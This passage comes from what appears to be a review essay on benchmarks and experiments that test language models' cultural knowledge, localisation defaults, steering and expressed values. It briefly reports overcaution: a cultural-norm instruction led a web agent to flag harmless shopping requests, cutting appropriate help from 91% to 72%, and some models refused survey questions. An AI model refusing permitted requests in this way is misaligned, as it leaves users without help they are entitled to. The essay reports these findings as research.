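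A developer who tests a model only on translated school subjects can learn a fair amount about how it will handle Swedish exams, but probably much less about its knowledge of Sweden. However, the study compares tests with each other and does not establish the size of any gap in knowledge.

### Everyday habits

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with questions about everyday life, such as what schoolchildren eat as a snack and when people have dinner. Its data extends BLEnD, a benchmark in which native speakers wrote questions on food, family, work, education, sport and holidays. For each newly added language and region, organisers recruited five people who had spent at least half their lives there, and told them to answer without search engines or language models. The full dataset covers 33 language-region pairs, including ones for Basque,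 Irish, Hausa and Sri Lankan Tamil.

Teams could enter systems for short answers, multiple choice or both, and 62 submitted final results. The organisers ran GPT-4.1 with simple instructions as a baseline. On the newly collected data, it averaged 92.7% on multiple choice but 59.5% on short answers. The two averages cover different mixes of regions, but there was also a gap for Morocco alone. On questions in English about Morocco, GPT-4.1 scored 84.9% when it could choose from four options and 43.4% when it had to produce the answer.

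The multiple-choice questions are easier because their options come from different countries. A model that recognises a Japanese breakfast and a French one can rule them out without knowing what Moroccans eat. The scoring method, however, lowers the short-answer results. The organisers' software counted an answer as right only if it matched one from the local respondents, after allowing for spelling and word endings. The organisers avoided looser matching because answers with similar meanings, such as "croissant" and "cake", can be culturally different. But when one team had people mark its Persian answers, the score was 18 percentage points higher than the software's. The true level of knowledge probably lies between the scores from the two formats.

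The best-ranked short-answer team combined a newer model, GPT-5.2, with a collection of regional cultural knowledge that the system searched before answering. It averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 on its own. The extra knowledge may have been of little use, or both systems may have been close to the highest score possible when answers are strictly matched against those of five respondents.

Some differences between places are too large for scoring alone to explain. On short answers in English, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2% for Singapore and 47.4% for Sri Lanka. Results on the older BLEnD data are less trustworthy. Two teams got perfect scores for China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some of the models were trained on the questions, which have been public since 2024.

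### Conduct

A model that can state a norm may still fail to act on it. In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested this on shopping sites and discussion forums with agents, which are language models that operate software to carry out a task. One request was for a loudly ticking clock as a gift for a friend in China who had just had a baby. In China, giving a clock suggests seeing someone off at their death. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 618 such requests across 17 countries, and had native speakers confirm the norms.

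Qiu and colleagues counted how often GPT-4's response acknowledged the problem. As a chatbot, GPT-4 did so for 22% of the shopping requests and 47% of the forum questions. As a web agent, it did so for only 5% and 6%. They then told the agent that it could stop if a request broke a cultural norm, and showed it two examples. The rates rose to 32% and 53%. A short instruction and two examples could not have taught GPT-4 the customs of 17 countries, so the model must already have contained information about many of these norms that the agent failed to apply.

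The instruction reduced the share of helpful and appropriate responses to harmless shopping requests from 91% to 72%. An agent that checks for offence will sometimes flag requests that are harmless. Even whether the original requests are offensive is debatable, since the person who wants the clock may know that the friend collects clocks.

In another experiment, every product on a made-up shopping page was unsuitable, such as a page with only ticking clocks. GPT-4 chose one of the products 35% of the time and GPT-4o 46%. These agents were weak by present standards, with GPT-4o completing fewer than 10% of general web tasks in the same setting, so the results are a poor guide to what agents do now. The difference between knowing a norm and acting on it may well persist, though. All the requests were in English, and GPT-4o both wrote them and graded most of the results. Qiu and colleagues checked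 its grades against human judgement on only ten cases per measure, and the correlation was about 0.5 for two of the four measures.

Newer tests of conduct avoid stating the norm or even the country:

- *CCBENCH* (2026) gives the model an earlier conversation in which a simulated user reveals cultural values through manners and decisions, without naming a background. The user then asks about health, and another language model checks the response against a list of what it should take into account.
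- *CRISP* (2026) turns quiz questions about customs into everyday scenes. Software rewrites any scene that gives the norm away.
- *WorldBench* (2026) has 1,600 tasks for agents in seven languages and eight cultures. It scores the state in which an agent leaves the files and applications, so a polite explanation earns nothing by itself.

These designs come closer to the problem of the dinner invitation, where a listener has to work out the norm from the situation, but somebody still has to decide in advance what counts as proper behaviour. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) has a language model check a conversation against a list of norms. The model gives 1 point if the speaker followed all of them, 0 if some were missing, and −1 for any breach. A person who skipped one courtesy because a friend was in a hurry would score 0.

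It is also not entirely clear which norms apply to a machine. *Cultural Compass* (2026) separates norms between people, such as table manners, from those that matter when a person talks to an AI system, such as conversational style. It cites research in which people expected less reciprocity from machines than from each other, though the size of the difference varied between cultures. A model may need to understand the norms of returning a gift to give good advice, even if people don't expect it to follow them itself.

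### The objection that these tests measure trivia

Several critics think that most cultural benchmarks measure the wrong thing. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 well-known ones, including BLEnD and Qiu and colleagues' test. Drawing on anthropology, they share Zhou and colleagues' objection to treating culture as something fixed, and they identify six recurring faults:

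- taking material from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male;
- treating a country as one culture;
- letting a few annotators represent a whole group;
- reducing moral judgement to survey-style choices;
- taking the majority's answer as correct where people disagree;
- removing the historical and social setting.

Some of their verdicts are open to question. They mark BLEnD down for relying on online platforms, although native speakers wrote its questions and answers from their own experience. In their summary table, they mark only four benchmarks for missing context, which is the rarest fault and the one closest to Smart and colleagues' complaint. Their criticism about annotators applies more widely, and five respondents are indeed few to represent all of Morocco.

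*Culture is Everywhere* (Cha et al., 2025) calls the usual approach a "trivia-centered paradigm" and adds that culture also affects tests that nobody labels as cultural. It cites an analysis that found 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. Even a seemingly general skill like writing an email depends on culture, since in Korea a message to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. Similarly, a Korean translation of "Good question!" can be grammatical and still sound awkward. A quiz about Korean festivals would not detect a model's failure in either case.

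Chen and colleagues, who design such tests, reply that facts are necessary for cultural competence but not sufficient. A model can apply them badly, but it cannot choose well without them. In their example, an online shopping assistant in Japan has to recommend an envelope for condolence money. One kind of decorative knot suits occasions that people hope will recur, so it would be offensive at a funeral. A fact that may seem trivial in a quiz therefore matters to the bereaved family. Oh and colleagues accept that such facts are important but object to stopping there.

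Bagheri Nezhad, like Adilazuarda and colleagues, accepts proxies as a partial view of a culture. Ousidhoum and colleagues agree that national borders are a narrow way to define culture, but defend using them because they needed a definition that volunteers could apply in dozens of places.

The critics are right about high scores. GPT-4 acknowledged almost half of the broken norms in forum questions as a chatbot but 6% as an agent, and no single quiz score could have predicted both results. Their objection is weaker against low scores on well-made factual questions. If a model cannot identify which knot belongs on a condolence envelope, a richer, more anthropological test is unlikely to show that it handles Japanese funerals well.

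The proposed remedies also have drawbacks. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. This would stop tests from penalising legitimate minority customs, but the more answers a test accepts, the harder it is to show that a model has failed. A test could keep a standard by requiring models to describe the range of views within a society. Oh and colleagues consider this more robust than matching one viewpoint, but more expensive.

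### Lost context or thin data

None of these tests can show why a model scores low. A model would fail the question about the Murut gong whether the training data had lost its context, as Smart and colleagues argue, or contained too little about the Murut.

MSQA is particularly unsuited to distinguishing failures caused by missing text from failures caused by lost context, because its rules exclude the cases in which lost context should matter most. Every question has a single answer that stays the same whoever asks, and a model can learn it from one sentence in an ethnography. When a model gets such a question wrong, the cause is far more likely to be that the sentence was rare or absent in its training data than that the sentence came without a record of its author and audience.

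People who learned a language in context can also do badly on a text when they lack exposure to the culture it describes. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) cites a 1979 study of reading comprehension in which American readers understood a story about an Indian wedding less well than Indian readers did, and the reverse was true for a story about an American wedding. The Americans had learned English from people they knew, in situations they could see, so their difficulty came from never having been to an Indian wedding.

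Tests of conduct are better suited to the question because their prompts include some of the context. If a model behaves badly even when the prompt describes the relevant scene, the prompt did not lack context. But the model's training may have contained few examples from that culture, or many examples that didn't show who was speaking to whom, and either could leave it unable to interpret the scene. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to train models on the same words with and without a record of the speakers and the occasion, then compare their conduct. Mukherjee and colleagues made such a comparison only for web addresses and place labels. For the shopping assistant that picks the wrong knot, researchers would train one model on the bare text of Japanese conversations about gifts, and another on the same conversations with a note of who was buying the envelope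 and who had died.

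## Experiments that separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge

GPT-4o called Japanese pumpkins orange when the question left out Japan, but not when it mentioned Japan. Veselovsky and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on seven models in five languages: English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They wrote or collected nearly 12,000 test questions, most of which offered one American answer and one from a country where Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali is spoken. One question was "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?", with Sergey and Bill as the options. Others covered food, laws, customs and the user's likely city. Each question appeared in English and in the other language, with and without the sentence "I live in [X]".

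### The localisation gap

Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference in performance the explicit–implicit localisation gap:

gap = accuracy in English with "I live in [X]" − accuracy in the local language without it

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 in Bengali for Aya-8B, a model designed to be multilingual. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a gap of 22 points, compared with 35 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

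This definition changes both the language and the mention of the country, so a model that reads Bengali badly would also show a large gap. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the question in the local language and put one local word in front of it, such as "borscht", "ruble" or "Moscow" for Russia. This closed most of the gap across models and languages. Adding one word can't improve a model's ability to read a language, so the result suggests that poor reading isn't the main cause of the gap.

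Some of the gap came from refusals. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about the user's city and 32% of those about the user's name. Declining is reasonable, since someone who writes in French may live in Dakar or Montreal.

To check that models were not just avoiding the American answer, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the smaller Gemma 2 a version of the test with five options, one from each country. When the question didn't name the country, the model chose the right answer 22–42% of the time, depending on the country, compared with 20% for guessing. When the question named the country, it was right 84–91% of the time. The model had the knowledge, although much of it was elementary, such as which of five cities is in Turkey when one of them is Istanbul.

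Naming the country in a prompt, which researchers also do to make models answer value surveys as a given nationality, can make the output less varied and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues asked models for stories, recipes and other short pieces, 30 times per prompt, and measured how similar the results were. The pieces were more alike when the prompt named the country, though only slightly for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated these pieces as more stereotyped. A user who mentions Turkey may get a story that is more Turkish but also more clichéd.

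All seven models date from 2024 and are now old, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to current systems.

### Whether newer models still assume the wrong country

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 44 questions in 12 languages. The questions, such as what the emergency phone number is or when the tax year ends, did not name a country. In languages other than English, half of the responses contained the American answer. If the models had favoured no country, only 26% would have done so, since some countries share an answer with the United States.

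Most of these responses still included the right local answer. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the local answer and added the American one unprompted. For example, when asked in Korean for the user's international phone code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, which is clumsy but not misleading. In 6.5% of responses, the model gave only the American answer. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the US date, 17 September 1787.

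Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. In every model family they compared, the further training made the American answer more common. It also made models list more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (r = 0.95). The extra answer from the tuned models seems usually to be the American one. Developers could plausibly weaken this tendency with further training, since further training strengthened it.

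Some American answers remained when the prompt named the country. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their errors. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that the American default is more than a fallback for missing facts. But the correlation could also arise because the more accurate models' remaining errors probably involve the hardest facts, where a model may still fall back on the country it knows best.

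A cleaner test uses facts that every large model has learned. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested units of measurement. In its English conversations, a user might mention buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask for the reading on a thermometer in a picture. The answer should be in Celsius for this user and in Fahrenheit for an American. The researchers separately asked the models which country the user came from.

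The best models identified the country about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. Even when the user stated the country, most models chose the wrong unit more often than they misjudged the country. Miao and colleagues then told the models to work out the user's background before answering. This closed most or all of the gap in the larger models, so those models could identify the country and knew which units it used, but had failed to combine the two.

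Smaller models still showed a clear gap with these instructions. Miao and colleagues call this gap an intrinsic limitation of language models, but it was narrower in larger models from the same families, so it looks more like a limitation of small models.

Their results also suggest that a model's default can differ from one topic to the next, rather than being American throughout. Without any clues, models that guessed a country usually guessed the United States, and they almost always chose dollars for prices, but they gave measurements in metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. Correcting a model's default for currency might therefore do nothing for temperature.

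*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports a similar split. Eight models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but skewed male when they generated media content in local languages such as Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili.

### Steering a model from the inside

Prompts show that a model can use its knowledge, but they don't show what changes inside it. Activation steering intervenes there. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the layers of the network update in turn. Veselovsky and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma 2 in three steps:

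1. They ran many prompts with "I live in Turkey" and the same prompts without it, and recorded the activation of the last token at a chosen layer.
2. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, called a steering vector, captures what the mention of Turkey usually changes.
3. They gave the model new prompts that did not mention Turkey and added the vector to its activations as it wrote the answer.

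In symbols, where *h* is an activation and α sets the strength:

v = mean(h with "I live in Turkey") − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

The procedure leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds no training text. On the five-option questions, steering raised the share of right answers from 42% to 72% for Bangladesh and from 29% to 53% for Turkey, but only from 23% to 31% for France. Naming the country still worked better, with at least 84% right in each case. The researchers searched for the layer and strength that worked best, which probably inflates the steered results.

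The most informative test used a vector made only from questions about people's names. The vector raised accuracy on the two-option questions about cities from 43% to 67%. Pairs of prompts about Sergey and Bill don't list Russian cities, so the model must already have contained that knowledge. The vector seems to have the same effect as mentioning the country in the prompt.

Steered stories were also more varied than those produced by naming the country. GPT-4o judged them less stereotyped in four of the five languages and more faithful to the culture, also in four. Steering sometimes produced details from a neighbouring culture, however. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for a traditional dance, the vector for Turkey produced the dabke, which the model described as Levantine, and the vector for Bangladesh produced a dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. Because GPT-4o is also a language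 model, it may miss subtler mistakes of this kind.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built vectors from features found by sparse autoencoders. These networks break an activation down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. One feature responded to olives and olive oil, and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The researchers fed the models about 200 statements on each of 22 countries and selected the features that best indicated the country. To steer towards Thailand, they strengthened the features more active for Thailand than for the other countries.

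One experiment compared steered writing with writing from a prompt that named the country. For Gemma 2 9B, two language-model judges preferred the steered version for faithfulness to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted version in 24%; the rest were ties. They preferred the steered version for the rarity of its cultural details by 53% to 17%. This suggests the models knew more than the famous dishes and festivals that an ordinary prompt tends to bring up.

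The margins in favor of steering are probably too large. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the weakest setting at which steered writing scored higher for culture than prompted writing, so they partly selected for the result they reported. A judge may also mistake an invented custom for a rare one. Steering alone did worse than prompting for Egypt and Israel, and did better when the prompt also named the country.

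The features also reflect how people write about a country. The most distinctive features for Russia mainly concerned sanctions and international relations, while those for France, Italy and India included their cuisines. Steering can bring out what a model associates with Russia, but those associations may reflect foreign news reports more than life there.

### The Masked Advantage

Naming the country tests whether a model makes the right assumption, but not whether it can reach local knowledge more easily through the local language or English. Comparing scores in the two languages is not enough to find out, because most models read English better. A model might associate a Nepali festival most strongly with Nepali words, yet score higher in English because it understands the question better.

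In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), Zhang, Fei and colleagues tried to separate these effects by testing 79 models in 13 locales, each represented by one language. For each locale, they asked general questions on academic subjects and cultural questions from local exams and similar sources, in both English and the local language. Every cultural question named the country, so a wrong assumption about the user's location could not explain a failure.

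The two sets differ in difficulty, so the researchers used an item response model, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability θ for each kind of question in each language. The probability of a right answer is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. An ability advantage of 1 multiplies the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by *e*, or about 2.7.

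Zhang and colleagues then calculated three gaps:

- The global gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English on general questions. It estimates how much worse the model handles the language.
- The local gap is the same difference on cultural questions.
- The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap. A positive value means that the local language does better on cultural questions than the model's general command of it would predict.

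| Languages, from fewest to most digital resources | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

(Some rows differ by 0.01 because of rounding.)

For Telugu and Nepali, the knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. Since e^0.95 is about 2.6, the odds of a right answer to a cultural question in the local language were about 2.6 times what we would expect from the general questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a general question correctly in English, and the same chance on a cultural question. In Telugu or Nepali, its chances would fall to about 23% on the general question and 43% on the cultural one.

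The knowledge gap was positive for 98% of model-locale pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages usually give better access to local knowledge, but that models' weak proficiency in those languages hides this advantage. The advantage appeared without any correction in languages where models were proficient, such as Chinese and French. The knowledge gap was also larger for models from the region. In Chinese, it was 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for the others.

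### Whether translation explains the result

The general questions came from MMLU and were translated from English into the other languages. The cultural questions were originally in the local languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general set and English scores on the cultural set, and both effects increase the knowledge gap.

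Suppose the local language has no special access to cultural knowledge, the true difference in language ability is *g*, and translation costs *t* in either direction. Then:

global gap = g − t

local gap = g + t

knowledge gap = (g + t) − (g − t) = 2t

Translation alone could therefore produce a positive gap everywhere. To account for the full 0.95 in Telugu and Nepali, *t* would have to be about 0.48, enough to lower a success rate of 50% to about 38%. Poor translations could cause a loss that large. The 98% figure doesn't rule this out, because a flaw in the design would affect nearly every model in the same way.

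Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the English version of every cultural question, and kept only questions that were translated faithfully and could be answered from the English alone. The share rated poor ranged from none in Telugu to 7% in Nepali. This filter should have removed most of the translation loss from the cultural questions. For the general questions, they relied on the quality of an existing translated set and describe no such check of their own.

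If the filter worked perfectly, the whole effect would have to come from the general questions. The local gap would then equal the true difference in language ability, which would be +0.22 for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. Models would have to be better overall in those languages than in English, which is hard to believe. Translation loss is therefore unlikely to explain the entire knowledge gap, but it could explain a good part of it.

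Native speakers may also overlook some of a model's difficulties. Someone from Nepal will recognise a festival's name in Latin letters, while a model may recognise it mainly in Devanagari, the script used for Nepali. Memorisation could push the result the same way, because MMLU circulates mainly in English and the local exams in local languages. The subtraction is also accurate only if a poor command of Telugu lowers a model's score as much on history questions as on physics problems, which may require a longer chain of reasoning.

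A fairer baseline would use general questions that were also originally written in the local language, such as chemistry questions from Telugu school exams, translated into English and filtered in the same way. Both sets would then be translated in the same direction, so most of the translation loss should cancel out.

Even if a knowledge gap persisted under this test, the model might not know much about the culture, because the test compares two routes to whatever knowledge the model has. Closing the gap may also require more data. Zhang and colleagues examined five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic, and all five did better on cultural questions in the local language than in English. The developers had improved the models' command of the language, which usually requires text in that language, though not necessarily text about cultural topics such as festivals.

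### What developers could change without new data

The prompting and steering experiments are stronger evidence that part of the shortfall comes from a default, which developers can correct in a trained model. Web search helped only slightly on MSQA. It can supply a missing fact, but it won't help a model that searches for the wrong country's tax year.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in factual memory more generally, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band first played at that venue). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall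 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first.

These criteria make the difference look larger, since one success counted as storage while one failed question counted against recall. But the pattern for obscure facts is relevant to culture. The best models had stored almost as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure facts was often over 25 percentage points lower. When allowed to reason before answering, models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

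Developers may be able to make such recall more reliable through training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers. The training made stored facts easier to recall without adding new ones, provided that the model sometimes answered correctly before training. The study did not concern culture, but developers could try the same approach with questions whose answers depend on the user's country.

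Someone would still have to decide which country a question implies. Spanish is spoken in about 20 countries, and Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. A model trained to assume that a question in Spanish is about Mexico would be right more often than one that assumes the United States, but it would still mislead a Bolivian who asks for an emergency number. Asking the user, or using a location the user has agreed to share, would be safer than replacing one default with another.

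These methods depend on knowledge the model already has, and the experiments mostly covered places it was likely to know something about. Khanuja and colleagues included only countries with at least 500 statements in their source collection. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia, which developers almost always train on. Zhang and colleagues dropped any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Even the languages with the fewest resources in their study, Telugu and Nepali, have millions of speakers and written exams. None of the experiments covers Kunwinjku, and a steering vector for Kabulwarnamyo would do little for a model that had learned almost nothing about the place.

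## Surveys of the values models express

Smart and colleagues cite only one experiment for their claim about capability, and it concerns values, which are harder to test than facts. A model that gives someone in France the American emergency number has made a mistake, but the question of whether divorce is justifiable has no agreed answer. Researchers therefore compare models' answers with those of people in different countries to see whose they resemble.

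### GPT-3 and its "American accent"

In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to summarise short texts that took a clear moral or political position. They chose the texts themselves, mostly from countries and languages they knew. A good summary keeps the position of the original, so they looked for summaries that changed it. Where they could, they compared the new position with American opinion in the World Values Survey, a questionnaire on beliefs and norms that social scientists give to people in about 120 countries.

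Some of the changes were large. Australia's firearms law makes gun ownership conditional on public safety, but one summary called it a step towards confiscating every gun and urged Australians to oppose it. In a 2015 speech, Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, defended admitting refugees, but a summary presented the speech as support for limiting immigration. The French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir mocked men who want a woman to resist before she gives in. One summary turned her criticism into dating advice, saying that women like dangerous men.

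The 2022 paper gives no counts for individual texts. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, went back to the original outputs and supplied them:

| Text | Summaries | Kept the text's values | Changed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| De Beauvoir on men's ideal woman | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Merkel on refugees | 20 | 6 | 10 |
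| French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 | Most of the rest |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 | 1 |

(Some of the other summaries were irrelevant or made no sense.)

GPT-3's summaries often failed to preserve a text's position, but there is weaker evidence that they shifted it towards American values. The summary in favour of limiting immigration was in German, and many Germans also wanted limits in 2015. Even on guns, Johnson and colleagues cite a 2019 poll in which only 47% of Americans put the right to own guns above gun control. GPT-3 badly distorted a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. The 2022 paper reports that texts by American authors often changed less, but a fair test would need a matched set of American texts, each summarised as many times as the non-American ones.

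Some of these outputs may just be poor summaries, because this version of GPT-3 was a base model. OpenAI also kept changing the model during the tests, and it no longer exists. The 2022 version of the paper, which Smart and colleagues cite, reported that summaries of the UN convention leaned against abortion. But in the 2026 version, seven of the eight summaries kept the convention's support for reproductive choice, and the other was only a complaint about the UN.

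Johnson and colleagues respond to the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that even a rare distortion matters when millions of people use a model. That is a good reason to look for distortions, but one bad summary in six is little evidence of which culture's values a model favours.

### A map of values

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a standard value survey instead of hand-picked texts. Their study, updated for publication in 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They chose ten questions that people in 107 countries and territories had already answered, on subjects such as happiness, trust, respect for authority, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride.

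The same ten questions are the basis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, on which social scientists place countries by their values. The method has four steps:

1. Average the answers that people in each country gave to each question.
2. Use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the two weighted combinations of answers that capture most of the variation between countries.
3. Plot each country, with its two scores as coordinates.
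4. Apply the same weights to a model's answers and plot the model.

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The distance between a model and a country is:

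d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being", or something similar, and asked it the ten questions. GPT-4o's answers placed it 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on the map. All five models were on the self-expression side, and the values they expressed were most like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

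Under a literal reading of the prompt, answers that resemble a Finn's are wrong, because the average person's values are not much like those. GPT-4o may have estimated world opinion wrongly, or it may have given its default answers regardless of the word "average". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o must have learned much about what Jordanians believe but applied it only when the prompt named Jordan.

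However, the same instruction moved GPT-4o's answers further from those of Finland (the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43) and Taiwan (from 2.40 to 3.94). It helped for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. The models may exaggerate whatever is distinctive about a country, much as the stories in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment became more clichéd when the prompt named a country. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar Western default in models that anyone can download. Software that searched for better prompts brought these models closer to most countries but failed for some.

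### Chinese models, American answers

The five models Tao and colleagues tested all came from one American company. Chinese models might well answer differently, since China's government requires them to embody socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people from both countries. The study used a 36-statement moral questionnaire on themes such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable.

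The researchers rescaled each set of answers so that only the relative ratings counted, then measured how similar each model's pattern was to each person's. A similarity of 1 means identical patterns, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite patterns. The models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity was about 0.30 lower to Chinese respondents than to Americans. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap slightly.

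The main World Values Survey comparison excludes five models because they refused to answer some questions, such as the one on abortion. More of them answered when the prompt gave them a nationality, and the pattern stayed the same.

On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from care, which both the models and the Americans rated higher than the Chinese respondents did. On the other survey, the models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Haslett and colleagues suggest that possible causes are the large share of English in web text, the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, and training models to be harmless. They can only speculate because the companies do not disclose their training data.

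A comparison with two countries cannot show that the models' values are specifically American, since the models' answers might be even closer to those of Swedes. The comparison also leaves out much of politics, because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some questions about security and political regimes. Chinese and American models might differ most on those questions.

In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) did find distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a Chinese model. The two results are compatible because both models can answer more like Americans than like Chinese people and still differ from each other.

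### Predictions, role play and advice

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four ways a prompt can bring in a country. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. They asked the question in the local language without naming the country, told the model where the user came from, told it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

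They measured the distance between each answer and the country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average improvement over asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the answers moved away from the country's.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
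| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Language alone made little difference or made the answers worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role play. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on democracy and trust in institutions.

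The remaining distance overstates the mismatch, because each model gave one answer while the people of a country gave many. If 62% of a country's people answer yes to a question and 38% answer no, a model that answers yes is still 0.38 away, which is the closest a single answer can get.

Tao and colleagues also warn that a model's questionnaire answers may not predict what it tells someone with a problem. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested advice directly. Three models responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other language models rated the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local values that Jeripity Venkata derived from the World Values Survey.

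That figure is unreliable. The study labels question 45 of the survey as the one on divorce, but Haslett and colleagues list divorce as question 185 in the same edition. If the labels are wrong, the gaps for individual countries mean little, including the surprising one for Japan, where models treated users as more collectivist than they are. Even with the right questions, a rating of 4 for a piece of advice does not measure the same thing as a survey answer rescaled to 4.

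Comparing one piece of advice with another avoids this problem. Responses to the American users averaged 4.23, while responses to users who wrote in English and said they were from India averaged 3.05. The models seem to have adapted their advice considerably, although the models that rated the responses also had access to each user's country, which may have influenced their scores.

A country's average values are a poor standard for good advice. One user in the study has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and their family objects to the therapy a doctor recommends. Jeripity Venkata compared the advice in this case with a survey question about religion, which tells us little about what a sensible local friend would say. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged the same case of depression as more severe, and were more likely to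 recommend a therapist, in English than in Chinese. The better advice depends on how ill the person is, which no value survey can determine.

### The case against the surveys

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether models have cultural values that a survey could measure. They tested three assumptions (stability, extrapolability and steerability) on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

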